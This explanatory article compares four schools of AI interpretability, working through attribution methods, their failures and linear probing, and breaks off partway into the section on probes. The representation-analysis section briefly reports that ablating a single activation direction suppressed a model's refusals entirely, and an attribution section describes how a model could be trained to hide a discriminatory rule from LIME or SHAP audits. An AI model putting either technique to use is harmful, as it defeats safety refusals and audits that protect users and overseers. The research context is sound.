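# Four schools of AI interpretability compared: feature attribution, representation analysis, mechanistic interpretability and neuroscience-inspired approaches

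## What interpretability explains, and how the four schools divide the work

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a trained neural network behaves as it does. It is needed because nobody writes a network's behaviour by hand. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Engineers choose a network's size, its training data and the score that training should improve, and an automatic procedure then sets the numbers inside the network.

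Four schools of researchers work on the problem: feature attribution, representation analysis, mechanistic interpretability and neuroscience-inspired approaches. Each has its own question, methods and idea of a good answer. To understand their disagreements, a reader needs to know roughly what a network contains.

### Inside a neural network

A network consists of many small computing units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum to produce its activation. One common function, ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) works through a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum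 is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87, which ReLU would leave unchanged. With a bias of −0.5, the sum would be −0.13 and the activation zero.

Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next, until the last layer gives the output. The layers in between are called "hidden". Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the network's errors. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations differ with every input. The pattern of activations in a hidden layer is a representation of the input, with the same information in a new form that may be easier for later layers to use.

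Large language models use a network design called the transformer. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". The model replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The vector then passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks, according to a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

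Each block has two main parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, based on how relevant each is to the current one, and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the stream. In the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the word "it" might refer to either noun, and a diagram in the textbook shows large weights on both "chicken" and "road" at that position. Attention does this several times in parallel, in separate "heads", each with its own weights. The other part, a small two-layer network called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately and adds its result to the stream.

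Leaving aside a rescaling step, one can write the stream after L blocks as a sum:

r(L) = r(0) + [A(1) + M(1)] + [A(2) + M(2)] + … + [A(L) + M(L)]

Here r(0) is the vector for the original token, and A(k) and M(k) are the vectors that the attention part and the MLP of block k add. At the last position, a final matrix turns the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The system uses the probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text and starts again.

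As Barez and colleagues point out, the sum lets researchers split a computation into the contributions of its parts. But the contributions are not independent, since what block 10 adds depends on what the nine blocks before it added to the stream.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

All of this is open to inspection. Keller and Eisenmann observe that people understand the hardware well, that the transformer's algorithm is a well-defined series of matrix multiplications, and that the developers chose the training objective. Models nevertheless show abilities that nobody predicted from these facts. A computer can use the full list of weights to work out the output for any input, but a person reading the list learns very little about how the model will treat a kind of request that nobody has tried, because the purpose of any single weight among billions is hard to make out.

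Davies and Khakzar (2024) argue in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that without some method of interpretation, we can only describe the algorithm a trained network carries out as "the forward pass", the whole calculation from input to output. Every network has a forward pass, so this description doesn't distinguish one network's algorithm from another's.

Testing a model's outputs does not show how it computes them either. Barez and colleagues note that two models can give identical answers through quite different computations, one using a sound rule and the other a shortcut that fails when conditions change.

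Biologists met a similar problem when they mapped every neuron and connection in the tiny worm *C. elegans*. The map alone was not enough to describe how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024, *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*). People who study artificial networks have the advantage that they can record every activation and rerun the system with one part changed, but they still need a description shorter than a full list of the connections.

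*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging how well people understand a network by how well they can predict its behaviour or achieve practical goals with it. This test does not specify what an explanation should describe, and the four schools differ on that point.

### Four questions about one model

| School | Question | What it studies | What counts as success |
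|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which parts of the input mattered? | One output and the input that led to it | Scores that match each part's real influence on the output |
| Representation analysis | What information does the model hold, and where? | Patterns of activations over many inputs | A property that researchers can read from the activations on new inputs, or change there with the expected effect |
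| Mechanistic interpretability | How does the model compute its answer? | Internal parts and the connections between them | A step-by-step account that reproduces the behaviour and survives experiments on the parts |
| Neuroscience-inspired work | What is the system doing and why, and how do its parts carry that out? | The whole system, from behaviour down to single units | Accounts at several levels that fit one another |

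After reading "The keys to the cabinet", a language model might give "are" a higher probability than "is". This is correct, though matching the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would have given the wrong answer.

A researcher in feature attribution would give each word of the phrase a score for its contribution to "are". The scores would apply only to this sentence. One would expect a high score for "keys" and a low or negative one for "cabinet", but scores that look sensible to a reader can still misdescribe the model. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches what the model computes, whether or not it sounds plausible.

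Representation analysis needs many sentences. The researcher records the activations at some layer for each sentence and trains a probe, a small classifier, to tell plural subjects from singular ones. If the probe succeeds on sentences outside its training set, the information is present in that layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that this doesn't show whether the model uses the information, so some researchers then try steering, in which they add a "plural" direction to the activations and check whether the verb changes.

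Mechanistic interpretability traces how the model gets from "keys" to "are". Some part of the model has to carry the information that "keys" is plural to the last position, and some later part has to raise the score of "are" above that of "is". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the school's ambition as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. Much of the work has the narrower aim of finding a circuit, which is a set of internal parts and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers often judge a circuit by whether it can reproduce the model's performance on a set of test sentences.

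He et al. use grammatical agreement to illustrate the kinds of explanation the neuroscience-inspired school seeks. They follow David Marr, who separated three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. At the computational level, the claim would be that the model can complete sentences grammatically. At the algorithmic level, one would add a procedure, for instance that the model locates the subject, identifies its number and then chooses the verb's number. At the implementation level, one would name the neurons that encode the subject's number. They also give the example of a cash register. It performs addition by some procedure, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying, and either gears or silicon can implement that procedure.

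The neuroscience-inspired school demands the most of a finished explanation. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that many studies find a component with a causal effect on some behaviour and stop, without identifying what operation the component performs. They think a complete account covers what the system does, why, how and where. Good mechanistic researchers would agree that locating a component is only a start. The two schools differ more in where they start. Vilas and colleagues want a theory of the behaviour to guide the search through the components, while many mechanistic researchers prefer to begin with the components and avoid theories they might have to unlearn.

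These answers are compatible. The word "keys" may have mattered most, layer 12 may encode plurality, and a particular attention head may carry that information forward. Disputes arise when someone treats one kind of answer as if it settled a different question.

The word "feature" makes such confusion more likely because it has two meanings. In feature attribution, it means a part of the input, such as a pixel, a column in a table or the word "keys". In mechanistic interpretability and much of representation analysis, it means a property that the model represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations (a weighted combination of units). Bereska and Gavves start with the traditional sense, an attribute of the input data, and then define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations. Barez and colleagues refer to input features when discussing attribution and,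 a few pages later, define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space. Adding an adjective distinguishes the two meanings, so the word "keys" is an input feature and a direction that stands for "plural subject" is an internal feature.

### Other ways to divide the field

This report's four-way division is one of several in use. Barez and colleagues sort methods into four main families: behavioural testing, input attribution, concept-based methods (including probes) and mechanistic methods. They have no separate family for neuroscience-inspired work. Their families differ in the kind of evidence the methods supply, from correlation to causal intervention. They call an analysis mechanistic if it engages with the model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them. By this definition, a probe becomes part of a mechanistic method once someone uses the direction it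 found to alter the model's behaviour, and steering would count as mechanistic rather than as representation analysis.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three threads of research. The first builds models that are interpretable by design, the second studies why a model made a particular decision, and the third studies how a model solved a general class of problems. Feature attribution fits the second thread, and mechanistic interpretability fits the third. The first falls outside the four schools as described here, since they usually study networks that someone else trained for another purpose. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes much the same division and gives linear models as its example of interpretability by design, because each coefficient shows what its input contributes.

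Davies and Khakzar borrow their scheme from the history of psychology. From the early 1950s, behaviourists explained people by stimulus and response, until the "cognitive revolution" of the 1960s shifted attention to mental representations and processes. In interpretability, the behaviourist period includes feature attribution and counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change in the input for the output to differ. The cognitive period came with large general-purpose models and has two branches. Semantic interpretation studies the representations a model learns, and algorithmic interpretation studies the operations it performs on them. These match representation analysis and mechanistic interpretability fairly closely. The two periods are not strictly successive, since Davies and Khakzar say that behaviourist and cognitive work began at about the same time and that each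 still needs the other.

Nearly every scheme includes feature attribution and mechanistic interpretability. Schemes differ most on the fourth school. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), for example, has the same first three groups, but its fourth is explanations in natural language. One could fairly argue that neuroscience-inspired work is not a school at all, because it shares so many tools with the others. The decoding models that He and colleagues recommend are closely related to probes, and Keller and Eisenmann also note that probing resembles brain-imaging methods. But the school has its own view of what an explanation must contain, which a division by methods alone would hide.

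### A network small enough to check by hand

The schools are easier to compare on a network whose every number fits on a page. This one has two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(a + b)

h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

An output above 0.5 means "yes" and anything else means "no". There are only four possible cases. When both inputs are on, for example, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so y is 2 − 2 = 0, which means "no".

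| a | b | h1 | h2 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

The network computes "exactly one input is on", or exclusive or (XOR). Jurafsky and Martin present it with the same weights, following an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. They also put the output through ReLU, which makes no difference here because y is never negative. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single perceptron, the simple kind of unit then in use, cannot compute XOR. A perceptron can only output "yes" on one side of a straight line through the plane of inputs, and no straight line separates (1,0) and (0,1) from (0,0) and (1,1), so the network needs a hidden layer. That layer's weights are stipulated in the textbook, not learned through training.

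## Feature attribution: which parts of the input mattered

The four-case network has so few possible inputs that anyone can try them all, but a bank's credit model may take in hundreds of columns of data. An applicant whom the bank turns down usually wants a reason for that one decision, not an explanation of how the model works in general. Feature attribution supplies a reason by giving each input feature a score, which is positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down.

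The case for feature attribution rests partly on this fit between question and answer, and partly on how easy its methods are to apply. Some only require sending inputs to the model and reading its outputs, so an outside auditor can use them on a system whose weights are secret. Others need the weights, but take only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

The scores can also reveal faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out messages, but the explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On a new set of web pages on the two subjects,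 the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) found a design flaw in a chemistry network in much the same way. The flaw caused several atoms in a molecule to receive identical scores even though they had different neighbours.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one prediction

Ribeiro and colleagues used a method of their own, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It relies on the fact that a complicated function can look almost straight over a short distance. To explain one prediction, a program takes these steps:

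1. Divide the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies with some of the pieces removed, by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using no more than a fixed number of pieces. Its coefficients are the scores.

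In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, the sum runs over the copies z, π(z) is a copy's weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In 2016, a laptop needed under three seconds to explain a prediction by a "forest" of 1,000 decision trees, with 5,000 copies. An image network took about ten minutes.

To check faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used at most ten known words per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. They also warned that LIME would fail if the model's output curves sharply even close to the input, because no linear model will fit it. It would also fail if a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", because every patch is sepia and removing some of them will not reveal the rule. They proposed measuring how well the linear model fits the altered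 copies of the input and showing the user that figure along with the scores.

Random sampling is another weakness. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the choice of copies as a separate source of uncertainty, which a single list of coefficients hides. Ribeiro and colleagues had thought the method fairly robust to random sampling.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights and penalty were heuristic choices. They replaced them with a result from game theory. Suppose several players earn a payoff together and want to divide it fairly. Let them join the game one at a time, note how much each newcomer changes the payoff, and average over every possible order of joining. The average is a player's Shapley value. In attribution, the players are the input features and the payoff is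 the model's output:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee call their version SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. First, the scores and a base value add up to the output. Second, a missing feature gets a score of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score does not fall.

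Exact calculation requires v for every set of features, which is more than a million sets for 20 features. The general problem is NP-hard, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes, so people use approximations. Kernel SHAP runs LIME's regression with weights derived from the theorem, and Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees.

Most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing, so someone must decide what v(S) means before the theorem singles out one answer. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes two common choices. One fills the gaps with values from other records, whatever the known features are, and the other averages only over records that match the known features. The two agree only when the features are independent. Suppose a model uses age and years in employment. Filling the gaps freely will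 produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the model's output for such a person means little. Matching records avoids this, but it can give credit to a feature the model ignores because that feature helps to predict one the model uses.

A bank could in principle also exploit these strange inputs to hide a discriminatory rule, by training its model to apply the rule to realistic applicants but not to the odd combinations of features that LIME or SHAP would send it. An auditor who sees only the model's outputs would be least able to notice. Sarpong and Commey count adversarial manipulation among the well-documented failures of attribution. It can change an attribution map almost arbitrarily while leaving the prediction nearly the same.

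### Gradients and integrated gradients

With access to the weights, researchers can measure more directly how much the output would change if an input changed very slightly. This rate of change is called the gradient. Training software already computes gradients, so getting them takes almost no extra work. Many researchers multiply each gradient by the value of its input, by analogy with a linear model, where each input adds exactly its coefficient times its value to the output.

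Gradients fail to show an input's importance where a function has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though raising x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

Their solution, integrated gradients, is to collect gradients along the whole way from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

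IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x(i) dα

The baseline represents the absence of information, such as a black image. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The score is the average slope, ½, times the distance, 2, which gives 1. Between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%.

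Because the method adds up all the small changes along the line, the scores must sum to F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues offer this property, called completeness, in place of a test of whether the scores are correct. They had tried to evaluate attributions by experiment, but could not tell whether a bad result came from the model, the attribution method or unnatural test inputs. So they asked which properties any reasonable method should have. Besides completeness, they wanted implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input should receive the same scores, even if they compute that output differently.

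The choice of baseline affects the result considerably. With a black baseline, a black pixel has x(i) − x′(i) = 0, so its score is zero even if the model recognised a black cat by its colour. Sarpong and Commey list alternatives, including a blurred copy of the image, the average input and a random sample of training examples, and users can pick whichever fits their question. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, though, that in ordinary use nobody knows the right explanation in advance, so users have nothing to tune their choice against.

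### Relevance propagation, from image classifiers to language models

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took another route. They treat the output as a quantity of "relevance" and hand it back through the network layer by layer, without creating or losing any on the way. A unit k with relevance R(k) passes to each unit i below it a share in proportion to what i contributed:

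R(i←k) = R(k) · a(i)w(i,k) / Σ a(h)w(h,k)

Here a is an activation, w is a weight, and the sum runs over all units h that feed into k. If a unit has relevance 4 and received +3 from one input and −1 from another, it passes back 4 × 3/2 = 6 and 4 × (−1)/2 = −2, which still add up to 4. The formula is undefined when the contributions sum to zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.

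Attribution is harder in transformers, because attention multiplies the attention weights by the information they select, and both depend on the input. Researchers disagree about how to divide the credit for the product. One version of relevance propagation, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and assigns all the relevance to the information. A newer version, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the two.

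With either rule, the scores can depend on how a programmer arranged the calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this for equal splitting with the product of 2, 3 and 4. If the computer multiplies 2 by 3 first, the output of 24 is divided into scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, so the rule violates implementation invariance. SHAP and integrated gradients avoid this problem because they depend only on the function.

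Arras and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by comparing five methods on sentences like the earlier example, where a verb has to agree with its subject. They built a set of about 29,000 natural examples and used each method to explain the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural verb forms. They then checked whether the subject was among the two tokens with the highest attribution scores. The methods included relevance propagation, gradients and ALTI-Logit, which splits the final residual stream into what each block added and traces the attention parts back to the input tokens.

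| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Relevance propagation, attention fixed | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Size of gradient | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

On the Llama model, the plain gradient was hardly better than chance, while AttnLRP identified the subject in 88% of cases. The methods ranked differently on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. Their test also relies on the plausible assumption that a model which picks the right verb does so because of the subject. If the model instead used another word to choose between singular and plural, a faithful method would score lower.

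You et al. avoided that assumption by comparing scores with leave-one-out, which removes one token at a time and measures how much the output changes. For BERT on short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On longer reviews, the two kinds of relevance propagation were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. But the best method depended on which deletion test they used. When they removed tokens cumulatively, most relevant first and then least relevant first, and compared the effects, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews.

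Leave-one-out is also an imperfect benchmark. A network might answer "yes" if at least one of two inputs is on. When both are on, removing either one alone doesn't change the answer, so each scores zero. Shapley values would give each input half the credit, which seems fairer.

Recent work has made relevance propagation easier to apply. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs it on the record of operations that training software already keeps for computing gradients, so it isn't tied to a particular architecture. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies an attention-aware version to a forecasting model and averages the absolute scores over many samples to estimate how much each input matters in general. Because relevance scores can be added together, a user can also total them for each sentence or retrieved document to estimate which passage an answer drew on.

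### The four-case network at (1,1)

With both inputs on, the network from the previous section outputs 0, or "no", and turning either input off would change this to "yes". Both inputs plainly matter. The methods give these scores:

| Method | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | −1 |
| Leave-one-out | −1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
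| Relevance propagation | 0 | 0 |
| LIME | between −1 and 0 | between −1 and 0 |

A small increase in either input raises both h1 and h2 by that amount, so the gradient of y = h1 − 2·h2 with respect to each input is 1 − 2 = −1.

Integrated gradients adds up each input's gradient as both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. Until they reach ½, only h1 is active, and the gradient for each input is +1. After that, h2 is active too, and the gradient is −1. The two halves cancel, so each input scores 0, even though the output rose to 1 at the halfway point before falling back.

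Shapley values cancel in a similar way. If a is added first, the output goes from 0 to 1, so a's contribution is +1. If a is added second, the output goes from 1 to 0, so its contribution is −1. These contributions average to 0, and the same holds for b.

The output is 0, so relevance propagation has nothing to distribute. LIME's coefficients depend on how it weights the copies. If the weight is 1 for a copy with nothing removed, ½ for a copy with one input removed, and ¼ for the copy with both removed, each coefficient is −⅓. Equal weights would make each coefficient 0, and weights that fall very steeply as more inputs are removed would bring it close to −1.

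A defender of integrated gradients can reply that 0 and 0 is the right answer for the baseline (0,0), where the output is also 0, so there is no difference to explain. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of turning off one input, but for turning off both it predicts an output of 2, when the true output is 0. Changing the baseline to (1,0) also helps, because integrated gradients then give 0 to a and −1 to b, which correctly shows that switching b on caused the "no". Shapley values averaged over all four possible inputs as baselines give −¼ each to a and b.

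None of these pairs of numbers shows that the answer depends on the combination of inputs. Showing that requires a score for the pair. Each input alone adds 1, so together they would add 2 if they acted separately. They actually add 0, so the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. The Shapley value splits the −2 evenly, which leaves 1 − 1 = 0 for each input. Reporting +1, +1 and −2 would describe the network completely, and methods such as Tree SHAP can estimate interactions of this kind. But the list of scores can become very long, since a text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, without counting groups of three or more. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that they had not addressed interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses.

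### Tests with randomised weights

Attribution became popular largely through heatmaps that highlight the pixels that mattered in a photograph. Many people judged these maps by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* whether the maps depended on the trained model at all.

One test replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the attribution maps at each stage. Another shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. An explanation of what a model has learned should change in both cases.

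When the model's weights were randomized, the maps from plain gradients changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass through each ReLU, produced nearly the same maps regardless. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled, and their rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost immediately. The outline remained partly because integrated gradients multiplies by the input, which leaves the image visible in the map.

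This seriously weakened the case for guided backpropagation and for judging maps by eye, but did less damage to the school as a whole. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the experiment with eight methods and found that all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned the test itself, because a trained and an untrained network may produce similar maps if a picture contains a single object and little else to highlight. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained networks to classify only one of them. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the correct object and passed.

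Passing is a low bar in any case. A method can depend on the weights and still misdescribe what the model does with them.

### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied what users can infer from a feature's score, such as whether raising the feature would raise the output or whether the output responds to it at all. They proved that for a broad class of models, including neural networks of reasonable size, users cannot reliably answer such questions from the scores of a method that is both complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are.

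"Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Together with completeness, this means that feature j's score must be f(x(j)) minus the average of f over the baseline, where f is that feature's function. The score does not depend on the slope of f near the applicant's actual value.

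Suppose an applicant has a credit score of 700 and the baseline is 500. In one model, the credit score's contribution rises from 0 at 500 to 0.4 points at 700 and is still rising there. In another, it rises from 0 at 500 to 0.5 at 680, then falls to 0.4 at 700 and is still falling. The attribution is 0.4 in both models, even though a slightly higher credit score would help the applicant under the first and hurt under the second.

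The theorem concerns the worst case. For any rule the user applies to the scores, there are models for which the guarantee is no better than a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments on eight standard datasets, so the problem is not limited to models chosen to make the rule fail. They cite a clinical study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. That inference is unsafe because an input can score 0 and still affect the output. In the four-case network, each input scores 0 at (1,1), but changing either one can reverse the answer.

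Defenders can make the narrower claim that completeness suits questions of accounting. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums. A customer may well want to know how much each of their details contributes to the difference between their premium and the standard one, and the scores show this. They don't show what the customer should change to pay less. For questions of that kind, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task exactly and then running the model many times on suitably altered inputs, which can beat more elaborate methods. This is still a form of attribution, but using it means giving up on one score for every purpose.

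### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues (2022) applied six methods to four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem.

Some disagreement between attribution methods is harmless because they measure different things. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, since it alone limits the result, while Shapley values split the credit equally. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. Sarpong and Commey argue more broadly that every attribution method relies on assumptions,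 which researchers should report along with the scores. They propose a ten-item checklist that includes the baseline and the treatment of absent features.

That is good advice for a research paper, but it helps a loan applicant less because the applicant does not choose the method. A lender with several defensible methods could show whichever explanation looks best.

When two input columns carry almost the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run may produce an equally accurate model that relies on the second. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* criticizes LIME and SHAP because their rankings can differ between equally accurate classifiers. This criticism seems partly unfair, since a faithful explanation should differ when the models rely on different inputs.

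*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states this difficulty as a theorem, with a computer-checked proof. When equally good models rank two inputs in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and still place one input above the other. The paper identifies two families of workable methods, one of which uses an ensemble of models. An ensemble makes sense for a scientist who wants to know which variables matter in the world, but less so for the rejected applicant, because one particular model made the decision to reject them.

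### Whether attributions help people

Early user studies were encouraging. Ribeiro and colleagues showed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who were not experts in machine learning, explanations from two versions of the newsgroup classifier, the faulty one and one from which the researchers had removed many of the misleading words. The faulty version scored higher on the original test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on the new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Most participants chose the version that worked better on the new pages. LIME helped them most, though a crude method that removes one word after another also led most of them to the right choice.

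In another experiment, workers marked words they thought the classifiers should ignore, and the researchers retrained the classifiers without those words. After three rounds, each taking under four minutes, the classifiers did much better on the web pages.

In the best-known study, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

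The change is large, but the experiment's design favours the method. The same students answered the same questions twice, and no comparison group took a second look at the pictures without the heatmaps. The fault was also a visible object in the wrong part of the image, which is the kind of fault a heatmap shows best. Ribeiro and colleagues' example of the sepia photographs would have been a harder test.

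Lundberg and Lee report that SHAP agrees with human intuition better than earlier methods do. This is an advantage if people's intuitions about the model are right, but if the model has learned something unexpected, agreement with intuition could hide it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* notes that users often trust LIME and SHAP too much. The husky experiment could not have detected this, because its explanations gave people a good reason to trust the model less. Measuring excessive trust would require showing people a bad model whose explanations look sensible and counting how many still reject it.

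## Representation analysis: what information the model holds, and where

A high attribution score for "keys" shows that the word pushed the model towards "are", but not what information the model took from the word. Some layer may have held the information that the subject was plural, or the model may only have learned that "are" often follows "keys". In representation analysis, researchers try to answer such questions by examining the model's activations.

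Representation analysis starts from the idea that networks represent concepts through patterns across many units, which Barez and colleagues trace to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others. Anyone with access to the model can record the whole pattern, which is a better way to find a concept spread across thousands of units than inspecting them one at a time or following every connection between them. Given enough examples of a property, a researcher can find the pattern that goes with it, then strengthen or weaken that pattern and see how the model's behaviour changes. The method requires few resources and is much the same for grammar, sentiment or honesty.

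Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction from a model's activations was enough to suppress its refusals entirely (cited in Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*).

### Concepts as directions

Most of the school's methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a model represents each property as a direction in the space of activations. An activation vector h is then roughly a weighted sum:

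h ≈ c(1)·v(1) + c(2)·v(2) + …

Each v is the direction for one property, and each c is the strength of that property in the current input. To measure a property, researchers take the dot product of h and v, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

The idea became popular with word2vec, a 2013 program that gave every word a vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding "woman" gave a point close to "queen". Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace today's steering vectors back to this arithmetic. They write that the early excitement faded because some interesting properties of word vectors turned out to be unrelated to the behavior of the systems that used them, and because the vectors' geometry reflected a word's frequency more than its meaning.

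The hypothesis has limits. If two directions are not perpendicular, the dot product for one also picks up some of the other. A model that represents more properties than it has units cannot make all their directions perpendicular. Models also represent some quantities along a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic published in October 2025, describes an example from a counting task. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that concepts can combine nonlinearly, depending on the structure of the text.

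A linear probe may also miss information that the model holds in another form. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that tracks a character's emotional state throughout a conversation, even when the character hides it. Their probe did well on dialogues like those in its training data, but the passages it scored highest in ordinary documents had little emotional content. They suspect that if the model keeps such a state at all, it does so nonlinearly or in stored information that attention retrieves when needed.

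### Probes and concept activation vectors

A linear probe turns an activation vector into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

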